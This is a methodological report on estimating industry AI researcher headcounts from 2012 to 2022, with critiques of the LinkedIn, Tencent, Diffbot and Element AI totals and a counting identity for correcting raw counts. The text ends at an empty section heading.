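# Estimating industry AI researcher headcounts from 2012 to 2022

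## What is being counted, and how a headcount is built

Industry AI researchers are people who work for companies and whose main job is to produce new methods, models or findings in artificial intelligence. Nobody took a census of them between 2012 and 2022. Analysts have instead searched LinkedIn profiles, counted names on conference papers and gathered laboratories' disclosures about their own staff. Published totals for 2017 and 2018 alone range from about 10,000 to 1.9 million people, largely because they cover different groups.

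The period starts with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. A neural network from the University of Toronto won by a wide margin, and large companies began to compete for the few people who knew how to build such networks. The period runs to the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stopping there also simplifies the count, because people were still doing practically all of the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model four AI laboratories up to 2024 and assume that AI systems contributed no research labour. They consider this assumption very defensible for 2023 and earlier, and borderline for 2024.

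### Why forecasters want the number

A count of past researchers helps to show how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency grows as the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls. Research effort combines human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. An error in the growth of the research workforce therefore affects the growth of effort in proportion to researchers' share. An earlier estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' salaries at roughly a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' share of research spending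 is also a third, overstating workforce growth by 30 percentage points overstates the growth of effort by 10 percentage points.

That can be enough to change the answer, because the return has a threshold at 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems did all the research, progress could accelerate if the return were above 1 and fade if it were below 1. They report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. On the simple ratio, an estimate of 1.2 drops to 1 if effort grew at 24% a year rather than the 20% the analyst assumed. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, concludes that the simple ratio probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a good deal, and warns that a wrong measure of inputs undermines all the analysis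 that follows.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the chance of developing artificial general intelligence, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. In one version of the forecast, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far has the same unknown chance of success. This version requires the growth rate of the AI research workforce. Davidson found no source that reported it, so he used proxies such as conference attendance and paper counts, which suggested anything from 3% to 21% a year. On the central settings, the chance of success by 2036 is 3.2% with the lowest growth rate and 11% with the highest.

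Later models also rely on makeshift measures. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumes a ballpark figure of 50,000 AI researchers. It multiplies that figure by a salary of $100,000 to get $5 billion a year, which it treats as possibly five times too high or too low. At that salary, the range is equivalent to 10,000 to 250,000 people. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a much looser measure, counting everyone who works in an occupation relevant to AI research.

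Whitfill and Wu use staff totals from the data company PitchBook, which do not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They argue that their results stay unbiased as long as the ratio between the two groups stays constant. That argument is fair for a growth rate, though shaky for a laboratory that begins selling a product halfway through the period. It does not justify using the totals to estimate the number of researchers.

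### From an AI skill to frontier research

The groups that analysts count fit roughly inside one another.

| Group | Who belongs | Who drops out at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| People who list an AI skill | Anyone whose career profile names machine learning, a tool such as PyTorch, or the like | Students, recruiters, hobbyists, people who use AI tools in some other job |
| People who build AI products | Everyone whose job contributes directly to making an AI system, including project managers and designers | The non-technical staff |
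| AI engineers and AI researchers together | Technical staff who build, scale, integrate or deploy AI systems, or who invent new methods for them | AI engineers, for whom new methods or findings are not the main product; researchers outside companies |
| Industry AI researchers | Company employees whose main work is producing new AI methods, models or findings | Researchers whose work does not aim at the most capable systems or methods of the time |
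| People doing frontier research | Industry researchers who aim to advance the most capable AI systems or methods of the time | |

The widest group depends on what people write about themselves, so it misses researchers with no online profile, even though they can belong to all the narrower groups. For the narrowest group, the standard for what counts as frontier research changed over time. Training a large image classifier met that standard in 2013, but by 2022 it was closer to routine engineering.

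Most published totals describe a talent pool, a loose mixture of the groups in the upper half of the table. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to tighten its own definition. In *Defining the AI Workforce* (2026), it argues that common methods fail to separate people who build AI systems from those who adopt AI tools and those whose jobs AI may change. Counting by occupation, it says, includes whole job categories when only some of their members develop AI, and misses AI developers with other job titles. Counting by skill can include anyone whose job posting or profile contains one term from a long list.

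CSET has replaced its earlier definition with the "AI development job", a role that requires specialised AI knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) puts the US total for 2026 at 519,000 workers, whereas the earlier definition gives nearly 28 million. The narrower definition is still far from isolating researchers, because it covers designing, training, scaling and deploying AI systems.

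*Technical Tiers* (2025), by the European policy think tank Interface, also doesn't separate researchers from engineers. It sorts 1.6 million people into the AI-curious, software and data professionals, and a top tier called "AI Researchers & Engineers". The study also gives a good reason not to trust job titles. One software engineer may spend 80% of their time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming.

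### Three awkward cases

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the standard guide to research statistics, defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It classifies people by the work they do, whatever their job title, degree or seniority. Developing new techniques and software counts as research, while operating research equipment and preparing computer programs are typical tasks of technicians. In this report, a research engineer who mainly devises new ways to split a model across thousands of chips is therefore an industry researcher, and one who keeps a training cluster running by scheduling jobs and replacing failed machines is an AI engineer.

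This definition is the hardest to justify, because a count of researchers leaves out engineers without whom the largest models of the period could not have existed. A measure of all the labour behind frontier AI would have to include them. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for separate counts of researchers and engineers for a similar reason, so that the two can be modelled as separate inputs.

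A data scientist at a bank is easier to classify. The person's profile probably lists machine learning, so a search by skill will find it, and a bank counts as industry. But if the job is to fit known methods to loan records, the person is at most an AI engineer, and may not be even that. Rathinam and Kinoshita find that only 52% of American postings for data scientists are for AI development jobs. A bank can still employ AI researchers, because the classification depends on the person's work and not on the employer's industry.

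A professor who spends one day a week at a company's laboratory counts as one industry researcher in a headcount and as a fifth of a person in a measure of effort, because the main work in both posts is producing new methods and the company pays a wage. Author counts miss the company job when a paper names only the university, and adding up the staff lists of universities and companies counts the professor twice. Someone who only advises the company under a consulting contract does not meet the definition of an industry researcher. The OECD includes such people when they work as an integral part of a company's research projects, but recommends reporting them separately as external personnel.

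### Headcounts, researcher-years and hires

A headcount is the number of people who do research, regardless of how much of their time they spend on it. The OECD prefers to count them on a fixed date, because counting everyone who worked at any point in the year tends to double-count people who changed jobs. Full-time equivalents measure effort as the hours actually spent on research divided by the hours in a normal working year. One full-time equivalent sustained for a year is a researcher-year. Someone who spends 30% of a full-time job on research contributes 0.3 of a researcher-year, and someone who joins at mid-year and does only research contributes 0.5. Nobody can contribute more than 1 in a year, however many employers they have. The OECD also suggests checking whether anyone below 0.1, about 20 working days, contributes enough to include.

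For the same group of people, the researcher-years worked in a year should be no more than the average headcount for that year. Adding up researcher-years over a decade gives total effort, not the number of distinct people, since one person who did research full time from 2013 to 2022 accounts for ten researcher-years.

Hiring figures count the people who join companies during a period. The number of researchers at the end of a year equals the number at the start, plus those who joined, minus those who left. A move between companies adds a hire but does not change the industry's total. Job postings are a less direct measure because, as CSET points out, employers do not advertise every job and some advertise jobs they do not intend to fill. Rathinam and Kinoshita find about 1.6 million American postings for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, but estimate that 519,000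 people held such jobs in March 2026. Adding up the postings would overstate the workforce by a factor of about three.

### The counting identity

Every source on this subject starts from some raw count, of profiles or authors or employees, and what a reader wants is the number of industry researchers behind it. One identity connects the two:

**true researchers = people counted × precision × industry share × research share ÷ coverage**

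Each term applies only to the people whom the earlier terms have left in:

- People counted is the number of distinct people in the source's total, without duplicates.
- Precision is the share of those people who really are AI engineers or AI researchers, in any sector. It takes out students, recruiters, product staff and mistaken matches.
- Industry share is the share of the remaining engineers and researchers who work for companies. It takes out universities and government.
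- Research share is the share of those company employees who are researchers. It takes out AI engineers.
- Coverage is the share of all industry AI researchers who appear in the source. Dividing by it adds back the ones who do not.

The identity is true by definition, so the only difficulty is finding values for its terms. If a source has already made one of the exclusions, that term equals 1. For example, the industry share is 1 when a laboratory states how many researchers it employs. *GATE* goes from 20,000 authors to 50,000 researchers, which amounts to assuming 40% coverage and setting every other term to 1. Its 50,000 therefore includes academics.

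Rathinam and Kinoshita measured both the precision and the recall (called coverage here) of their software, which sorts job postings by whether they describe AI development. They tested it on 108 postings that they had labelled by hand, 45 of which were for AI development jobs. The precision of 86.0% and recall of 95.6% correspond to the software picking out 50 postings and getting 43 right. Multiplying 50 by 0.86 and dividing by 0.956 gives back 45. The 86% should not be carried over to other data, because precision depends on the pool of postings as much as on the search rule. The postings they drew on deliberately included an extra sample that mentioned AI or machine learning, whereas AI development jobs make up only about 0.3% of all the postings they classified.

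This example shows the whole calculation with invented round numbers. A search finds 100,000 profiles. Precision is 50%, so 50,000 of them are engineers and researchers. Of these, 80% work for companies, which leaves 40,000, and 30% of those, or 12,000, are researchers. If the search finds 60% of all industry researchers, the true number is 20,000.

The easiest mistake to make is taking a share of the wrong group. In the invented example, industry researchers make up 24% of the 50,000 engineers and researchers. An analyst who finds that figure might enter it as the research share, but it already excludes academics. Applying the industry share as well removes them a second time and lowers the answer from 20,000 to 16,000.

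Errors also multiply. If precision, research share and coverage were each wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 3.4. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a combined factor of about 2 and a fourfold range of 10,000 to 40,000.

Converting the headcount into research effort requires the average headcount over the year and the share of time spent on research. Suppose the invented 20,000 is a year-end count, the count a year earlier was 12,000, and growth was steady in between. The average over the year was then 16,000. If these people spent three quarters of a normal working year on research, they supplied 12,000 researcher-years, well below what the year-end headcount would suggest. This correction is too large to skip in a field that is growing quickly.

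For a yearly series, keeping terms such as precision and coverage constant matters more than getting them right. If precision stays at 50%, it doesn't affect the growth rate. But if coverage rose from 50% to 60% in a year because more researchers had put their careers online, the raw count would rise by a fifth even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

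## Totals published by LinkedIn, Tencent and Diffbot

Three much-quoted totals of the world's AI workforce date from 2017 and 2018. LinkedIn counted 1.9 million AI professionals among its members. The Chinese internet company Tencent put the total at 300,000, and Diffbot, a Californian company that extracts facts from web pages, found 720,325 people with machine-learning skills. LinkedIn and Diffbot counted profiles in career records, while Tencent's researchers worked mainly from data about companies and universities.

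### From a listed skill to a national total

LinkedIn's members enter skills, job titles and job descriptions on their own profiles, and LinkedIn matches these entries to a standard vocabulary. According to the OECD's methodological note *LinkedIn data*, the vocabulary includes more than 41,000 skills, which LinkedIn's taxonomists have sorted into 249 groups. The AI group contains broad subjects such as machine learning and computer vision, as well as software tools such as TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks.

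The analyst then needs a rule for who counts. The loosest rule includes anyone with at least one skill from the AI group. LinkedIn used it for the hiring figures in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of Stanford University's annual survey of the field. LinkedIn later adopted a rule based on occupations. It groups job titles into about 3,600 occupations, labels an occupation as AI if AI skills are prevalent in it, and counts everyone in those occupations as AI talent. This rule includes all data scientists, even those who do not develop AI, and can miss researchers whose title is simply "software engineer".

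Finally, the analyst counts the members who pass, using the location on each profile. None of these steps tests whether members can do what their profiles list.

### Faults in the raw material

Some people list AI skills because employers want them. Roca (2019), in *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members*, describes members adding "trendy" skills without any training or experience in them. Roca had worked on LinkedIn's data at Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. A keyword search also returns recruiters, sales staff and public speakers whose work involves AI but who don't build it. Roca does not say how many profiles belong to such people.

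In 2017, the Chinese recruitment site BOSS Zhipin found that nearly 30% of the people seeking AI jobs through the site fell far short of what employers asked for, often because they knew only basic programming. This figure is only a rough indication of LinkedIn's error rate, because jobseekers have more reason to exaggerate than people with settled careers.

Roca tried to remove the false matches with a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Labelling thousands of profiles by hand took too long, so he trained it on job advertisements. The positive examples were advertisements with AI keywords, and the negative examples also had AI keywords but had titles containing words such as "sales", "recruiter" or "product manager". The best version misclassified 8 of 2,858 test advertisements, an accuracy of 99.7%.

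That result is weak evidence about real profiles. Roca acknowledges that he had no labelled profiles to test the program on. The job titles he used for labelling were also part of the text the program read, so it could appear accurate just by picking out the same words. He kept only profiles that scored at least 0.95, a threshold he calls arbitrary. He expected other thresholds to give similar rankings and percentages, which is reasonable, but a headcount would change with the threshold.

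Outdated profiles cause a different error, because Roca's method relies on each member's current or latest listed position. A researcher who becomes a manager stays in the count until they update their profile. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), LinkedIn compares its hiring figures month by month to allow for late updates. This does not correct for people who never update their profiles.

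LinkedIn's coverage also varies greatly between countries. Weiner, Ó Muineacháin and Pospisil (2017), in *How LinkedIn’s Economic Graph helps to create jobs and growth*, report 23 million members in the United Kingdom and 10 million in Germany, Austria and Switzerland together, although those three countries have about one and a half times as many inhabitants as the United Kingdom. LinkedIn's 2017 report found 140,000 AI professionals in the United Kingdom and about 30,000 in Germany, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. The difference in membership accounts for a factor of at least 2.3, which is around half of the gap or more on a proportional scale.

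Changes in vocabulary may distort a series covering 2012 to 2022 more than anything else. TensorFlow came out in 2015, so nobody could have listed it as a skill in 2013, when many of its later users were already building neural networks with other tools. The World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is shaking up the job market* reports that AI skills on LinkedIn increased by 190% from 2015 to 2017, or about 70% a year. That increase combines people entering the field, people relabelling work they already did, and growth in LinkedIn's membership.

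Relabelling can account for much of the growth in counts of AI workers. The State of AI, a news site, reports that a count of AI-skilled workers by the property company CBRE rose 131% in two years, while the technology workforce that includes them grew about 3%. Many people already in that workforce had therefore probably added AI to their profiles. The count dates from 2026, when AI skills were more fashionable than in 2017, so it may exaggerate the effect for the earlier period.

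### LinkedIn's 1.9 million

*AI talent numbers in China set to rise* (Zhou, 2017) reports that LinkedIn published its total on 6 July 2017. The total covers members at the end of March that year. *Top 10 countries with most AI professionals* (Wu, 2017) lists more than 850,000 in the United States, 150,000 in India, 140,000 in the United Kingdom and 80,000 in Canada. France, Australia and China had just over 50,000 each, though LinkedIn's coverage of China was weak. The United States accounted for about 45% of the total.

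According to TechNode, LinkedIn defined the field broadly, including deep learning, voice recognition, autonomous driving and language processing, but counted only technical roles such as engineers. It left out marketing staff, which should have removed many of the salespeople Roca is concerned about, but it did not separate researchers from other technical staff. Xinhua's *China important AI professionals' destination* (2017) describes most of the 850,000 Americans as software or hardware developers.

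Other details reported by TechNode also suggest a pool of established engineers. Worldwide, 65.4%, or about 1.24 million people, had more than ten years' experience. They must have started work before spring 2007, more than five years before the 2012 ImageNet contest. This presumably includes experience in any technical job, since an AI industry of that size did not exist in 2007. The chipmaker AMD and the computer manufacturer HP were among the ten largest employers of AI staff in China, which fits a definition that included a lot of hardware work.

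In the United States, 26.7% of the pool, or about 227,000 people, had previously worked in higher education or at research centres. This figure can't be taken as a count of researchers, because universities also employ programmers and technicians, and some former academics take ordinary engineering jobs. Converting LinkedIn's total into a number of industry researchers therefore requires both a precision and a research share from other sources.

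### Tencent's 300,000

In December 2017, Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin published *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书*, a white paper on AI talent worldwide. It gives a total of 300,000 people, with about 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in universities. The university group is spread over 367 institutions and includes more than 70,000 postgraduates and just over 6,000 academics, with the remainder unspecified. The research team estimated the university numbers using CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, as its index of universities.

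For data on companies, the team used two databases of start-ups, Venture Scanner and the Chinese service ITjuzi. The white paper doesn't show how the 200,000 was calculated, but it may have been calculated from other figures in the paper. The white paper counts 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide in June 2017. The 1,078 in the United States had about 78,700 employees and the 592 in China about 39,200, an average of 71 per start-up across the two countries. If the remaining 947 were the same size on average, AI start-ups had about 185,000 employees worldwide. The white paper also estimates that the research teams of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu, Tencent and Facebook had a total of 5,000 to 8,500 people. Adding them gives 190,000 to 193,000, close to the published figure.

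The team may have reached 200,000 in some other way. If it used this sum, most of the total is the full staff of AI start-ups, including accountants and salespeople. The total would also leave out AI engineers at banks, carmakers and other ordinary companies, so it could be too high or too low, depending on the purpose.

The research teams at the six large companies are closer to what a count of researchers should include, and they make up only 2.5% to 4% of the 200,000. Even some of these teams did not work on AI. According to the white paper, 5 of IBM Research's 12 teams and 7 of Microsoft Research's 11 did.

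The white paper also says that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could lead the development of AI. In *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, Chen reports this as the number of people capable of steering research and development, which sounds like a count of elite researchers. But from nearly 1,000 leading figures, the white paper's team chose to describe in detail 204 scholars, 81 company founders and executives, 50 heads of corporate laboratories and 24 investors. The scholars had generally published more than 30 papers at top AI conferences since 2006.

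The team acknowledged that it had finished the study in about two months, used databases that were not censuses, and filled some gaps with the average of neighbouring values. The Verge, in a passage reproduced by Slashdot, called the figures "unavoidably speculative" and noted that the study explained little about them. Roca similarly complains that the methods behind published estimates of the AI workforce are rarely detailed, and that where they are, the estimates turn out to be working assumptions based on biased data. Tencent's white paper lists LinkedIn's July report in its bibliography but does not explain why its own total is less than a sixth of LinkedIn's.

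### Diffbot's 720,325

In December 2018, Diffbot (2018) announced that it had found more than 720,000 people skilled in machine learning, using a database of facts its software had collected from the web. Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* (2018) puts 221,592 of them (30.8%) in the United States and 59,980 in India.

Diffbot's software read CVs, personal pages, company staff biographies, university directories, news stories, scholarly papers and professional sites such as GitHub. It looked for phrases such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "TensorFlow" and used the surrounding text to work out their meaning, so that it would not count a drummer in a band called Machine Learning. This approach can find people who have no LinkedIn profile. Mike Tung, Diffbot's chief executive, told Xconomy that leading academics and company experts were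 easier to find on these sources than on LinkedIn, where new graduates and jobseekers commonly create profiles. He may be right about the leading experts, but most people in LinkedIn's AI pool were not beginners if two-thirds of them had more than ten years' experience.

Reading more pages improves coverage but not precision. Diffbot's count includes professors, engineers who can build entire machine-learning systems, and practitioners who write code. Tung accepted that employers would still have to check candidates' expertise through interviews and tests. Xconomy's account gives no error rate.

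Diffbot's total is 26% of LinkedIn's for the United States and 47% for the rest of the world. A stricter standard alone should have reduced both totals by similar proportions, so the two companies did not simply apply different standards to the same people. Some of the difference may come from the 21 months between the counts, but Diffbot also searched in several languages and did not depend on where LinkedIn was popular.

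In Diffbot's breakdown by employer, Google and Microsoft had the most machine-learning experts in the United States, with just over 4,000 each, but together they employed only about 4% of the American total. A count of people with machine-learning skills therefore mostly includes people who worked elsewhere.

### Hiring rates and skill penetration

LinkedIn's later statistics are mostly ratios. Roca wrote in 2019 that LinkedIn's research programme, the Economic Graph, had a policy of not publishing raw counts. LinkedIn has since published at least one, a worldwide total of new AI roles given in Shapero (2026), *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*. Neither this total nor the earlier 1.9 million is a count of researchers.

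The Stanford AI Index and the OECD have both published the ratios, which answer different questions.

| Indicator | Definition | What an analyst would also need for a profile count |
|---|---|---|
| AI hiring rate | AI talent who started with a new employer during the period, divided by all LinkedIn members in the country | LinkedIn's membership, the AI profile count at the start, and the number of people who joined or left the AI pool |
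| Relative AI hiring index | Growth in the AI hiring rate divided by growth in the overall hiring rate | All of the above, the overall hiring rate, and AI hires in the base year |
| AI skill penetration | Average share of AI skills among the 50 most characteristic skills of each occupation | The number of people in each occupation and the share of them who qualify as AI talent |
| AI talent concentration | AI talent divided by all LinkedIn members in the country | LinkedIn's membership |

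The definition of the hiring rate changed between editions. AI Index in 2019 counted LinkedIn members with any AI skill and set the average for 2015–16 equal to 1, so a value of 3 for Singapore meant the rate had tripled. By 2022, Stanford HAI was also counting members in AI occupations who listed no AI skill, and had changed the base to the average month of 2016. A series that joined the two would reflect the change in definition as well as any change in hiring.

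The relative index is even further from a headcount. On Stanford HAI's definition, both hiring rates have the same denominator, LinkedIn's membership in the country, so it cancels out:

**relative AI hiring index = (AI hires now ÷ AI hires in the base year) ÷ (all hires now ÷ all hires in the base year)**

New Zealand had the highest value in 2021, at 2.42. If overall hiring had stayed flat, a rise in monthly AI hires from 100 to 242 would give that value, and so would a rise from 10,000 to 24,200. The index can also rise while AI hiring falls. If AI hires drop by 40% and all hires drop by 50%, the index is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2.

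With the number of AI hires in the base year, one could convert the index into numbers of hires, including moves between companies, but not into headcounts. Multiplying LinkedIn's 1.9 million by the index would be wrong because the 1.9 million is the number of people in the pool, while the index tracks the rate at which they change jobs.

Skill penetration measures the share of an occupation's most characteristic skills that are AI skills. LinkedIn counts how often people in an occupation list each skill. It then gives less weight to skills that are common across occupations, such as Microsoft Word, and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. If four of the 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, penetration among engineers is 8%. Relative skill penetration divides a country's average penetration across occupations by the global average for the same occupations.

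Doubling the number of people in every occupation, with the same mix of skills, would leave both versions of the penetration measure unchanged, so neither measures the size of a country's AI workforce. Stanford HAI gives India a relative penetration of 3.09 for 2015–2021 and the United States 2.24, but LinkedIn's own total for 2017 included nearly six times as many AI professionals in the United States as in India.

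The OECD limits these comparisons to countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force and where there are at least 10 AI hires in any given month. It makes an exception for India because of the country's economic importance, and Stanford HAI does the same for India and China. The rule excludes countries with very little data, but it treats 40% and 80% coverage alike. The coverage threshold also refers to all workers, not just AI researchers. Roca considers LinkedIn strong among people in information technology, so it could cover AI researchers much better than the general workforce, but he offers no measurement.

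AI talent concentration is the only indicator in the table that converts easily into a count. In a hypothetical country with 20 million LinkedIn members, a concentration of 0.5% would mean 100,000 AI profiles. Repeating the calculation each year would give a time series, provided that LinkedIn disclosed its membership for every year. The series would still include data scientists, and it could become inconsistent whenever LinkedIn revised its list of AI occupations. *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI* announces one such revision, which made the definitions more specific.

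## The three Element AI talent reports

Element AI, a company in Montreal, counted a much narrower group than LinkedIn, Tencent or Diffbot. Its first Global AI Talent Report, in 2018, found 22,064 people, largely because it required a doctorate. The second found 36,524 in 2019, and the third found 477,956 in 2020. Most of the increase between the second and third reports comes from a change in the criteria for including people.

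The reports came from the office of Jean-François Gagné, Element AI's chief executive and a co-founder along with the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The company sold AI software and advice, and hired from the pool it was measuring. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, points out that customers who doubt they can hire their own experts have more reason to buy such services. Gagné replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was holding back his own company. Either motive favours a low number. But the totals rose with every report, so the changing definitions are a bigger problem for anyone using them than a bias towards low numbers.

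### The 2017 estimate of fewer than 10,000

Element AI's best-known figure is older than the reports. In October 2017, the New York Times article *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent* stated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. It credited the figure to Element AI, which it called an independent lab.

Writers soon used the number for a broader group. Yao (2017), in *How To Beat Google and Facebook In The War For AI Talent*, applied it to people qualified for state-of-the-art research and engineering. By February 2018, Bloomberg was applying it to people with the expertise to create machine-learning systems, a group that would include many ordinary engineers. Roca notes that the European Commission's in-house strategy centre also used the number in a March 2018 paper on European AI policy.

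Element AI eventually explained, according to IndustryWeek, that the figure came from a search limited to people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. Such a search includes professors and students as well as company staff, along with people who published once and then left the field. It misses company researchers who never went to a conference. The search must also have covered few conferences or used a strict threshold for activity, because the company later found more than twice as many authors in a single year. The figure is therefore neither a headcount for 2017 nor an upper limit on one.

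### The 2018 search for doctorates

For its first full report, Element AI searched LinkedIn. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* sets out the conditions that a profile had to meet:

- a doctorate, awarded no later than 2015;
- a mention of AI together with a specific subject such as deep learning;
- experience with Python, TensorFlow or Theano, an early library for building neural networks.

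The search returned 22,064 people, of whom 9,010 (41%) were in the United States, 1,861 in the United Kingdom and 1,154 in Canada.

These conditions should remove most of the recruiters and salespeople who turn up in a plain keyword search. They don't remove academics, because a professor of computer vision who writes Python also meets them. They also don't separate researchers from engineers, because a bank's data scientist with a doctorate can meet them too. The search leaves out every company researcher without a doctorate, though the New York Times reported that companies were paying AI specialists, including some without doctorates, $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The 22,064 could therefore be too high or too low as a count of industry researchers.

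Element AI's search found 386 people in India, and the Indian news site FactorDaily asked local practitioners about the figure. Rishabh Kaul, co-founder of a recruitment technology company, said that India had about 7,000 to 10,000 data scientists and that roughly 2% had doctorates. That implies 140 to 200 people, or 36% to 52% of Element AI's count. Kaul did not question the work of the people Element AI found, and some AI researchers would not call themselves data scientists, so this comparison is weak evidence about the search's precision. Vijay Gabale, the technical head of a start-up, thought 386 was very high and doubted that more than 100 people would have an impact through publications or in industry, which is a stricter standard than the search used.

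Element AI also ran a stricter search that required named software such as Torch, Caffe or NLTK, to exclude people who used AI as a buzzword. It found 6,138 people, of whom 1,735 (28%) said they were available for work, compared with 3,074 (14%) in the main search. One likely reason is that jobseekers fill in their profiles more thoroughly. If so, the stricter search favors jobseekers as well as people who know more about AI, and it misses settled researchers who saw no need to list their software.

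A separate search of conference programmes produced about 5,400 names. Bloomberg describes these people as another group at the cutting edge of research. This is more plausible than BetaKit's account, which includes them in the 6,138, because conference experts would then make up 88% of the profiles. The group is closer to frontier research than any group the LinkedIn searches found, but it still mixes people from companies and universities.

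Later users of the reports have also blurred these groups. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) cites the 2018 report as finding that only about 25% of the 22,000 knew the technology well enough to help teams take it from research to application. A quarter of 22,064 is about 5,500, close to both the conference group and the stricter search. But being able to apply research is different from doing it, so the 25% cannot be used as the share who do research.

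### Before or after 2015

Bloomberg reports the opposite condition, that people had to have earned their doctorates since 2015. It says that removing this restriction raised the total to at most 90,000.

BetaKit's version is more likely to be right. It says that Element AI set the date to allow for years of work experience, and a rule that admitted only recent graduates would have done the opposite. But BetaKit's version does not fit Bloomberg's explanation of the 90,000. If the main search covered doctorates up to 2015, removing only the date limit would have added about 68,000 people who finished in 2016, 2017 or the first weeks of 2018, three times as many as in all the earlier years together. Training did not grow that fast, at least in the United States, where Zwetsloot and colleagues report that the number of doctoral students in computer science barely changed between 2007 and 2017.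 The looser search probably also dropped another condition, perhaps the doctorate itself, so it would be unsafe to describe the 90,000 as people with doctorates.

The search had a cut-off at 2015, so it left out everyone who had finished a doctorate in the two years before the report, when companies were competing hardest for new graduates. If 2015 had been the start date instead, the search would have left out nearly all the senior researchers, including most heads of laboratories.

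The cut-off also affects the growth rate. If the search had included doctorates earned since 2015, it would have covered about three years of graduates in early 2018 and four in early 2019. The total would have risen by about a third even if universities had awarded the same number of doctorates every year. If the search had included only doctorates earned up to 2015, no new graduates could have entered the count, and any increase would have come from earlier graduates who moved into AI, joined LinkedIn or rewrote their profiles.

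### Two growth rates in the 2019 report

The second report repeated the LinkedIn search and greatly expanded the conference search. Element AI (2019) reported 36,524 self-identified specialists, up 66% from 22,064 the year before. According to VentureBeat (2019), the report also found that 22,400 people had written at least one paper for 21 leading conferences in 2018, 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015.

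Over five years, a workforce growing 66% a year becomes 12.6 times as large, while one growing 19% a year becomes 2.4 times as large.

Neither rate measures industry researchers. The profile count can rise when people with doctorates add fashionable terms to their profiles, a problem that affects all of LinkedIn's data. It also rises when people change fields. The New York Times described small companies hiring physicists and astronomers for their mathematical skills. Once such people had learned Python and some deep learning, they would have passed the filter whether or not they did research. Yoan Mantha, who worked on the 2019 report, describes its LinkedIn results in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) as the number of people who *self-report* a doctorate and the required skills. The same account mentions "notable growth and expansion" in "self-reported AI expertise", which is a more careful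 claim than growth in the number of experts.

If Element AI kept the cut-off at 2015, none of the 14,460 additional people were new graduates. If it moved the cut-off to 2016 to require the same amount of experience, one more year of graduates became eligible, but they could hardly account for the whole increase, which was two-thirds the size of the pool found the year before. Either way, most of the growth came from people who already had doctorates when Element AI made its first search.

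The author count is harder to inflate, since an author has to get a paper accepted, but it depends on which conferences are included. Element AI says it used 21 conferences, "up from three conferences in 2017". The 19% would be worthless if it compared authors at 21 conferences with authors at three.

The 19% increase can't be relative to the 5,400 conference experts in the 2018 report, because an increase of 19% to 22,400 implies about 18,800 authors in 2017. Element AI must therefore have recounted the 2017 authors at a wider set of conferences. The 36% rise since 2015 likewise implies about 16,500 authors in that year. If the set of conferences stayed the same, the number of authors grew by about 7% a year from 2015 to 2017 and then by 19% in 2018.

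Even a fixed list of conferences can cover some years better than others. The European Conference on Computer Vision, for example, meets only in even-numbered years. If Element AI included it but not the International Conference on Computer Vision, which meets in odd-numbered years, the 2018 count would include a large meeting that was missing in both 2015 and 2017. The 19% rate is therefore best treated as approximate.

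Larger teams can also raise the number of authors without any change in the amount of research. Python Programming Learning Circle, a publisher of programming tutorials, summarized the 2019 report in *Where Are the World's AI Experts?*, which says the number of papers grew 16% in a year and 25% from 2015. The number of authors grew slightly faster over both periods, so the number of distinct authors per paper rose by about 9% in three years.

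Comparing the conference figures in the two reports wrongly suggests rapid growth, from 5,400 people to 22,400, because the second figure covers more conferences. *AI's Gender Imbalance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that women were 12% of contributors to three machine-learning conferences in a 2018 study by Element AI and the magazine Wired, and 18% of authors at the 21 conferences in the second report. The difference probably arose because the 18 added conferences, which extended to subjects such as robotics and language processing, already had a higher share of women among their authors, although Python Programming Learning Circle presents it as a rise over one year.

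Country figures can be misread in the same way. OpenGov Asia, citing the 2019 report, wrote that India had 555 AI specialists. Those are conference authors, while the 386 counted the year before are LinkedIn profiles of people with doctorates, so the 44% difference doesn't measure growth.

### How many of the authors worked in industry

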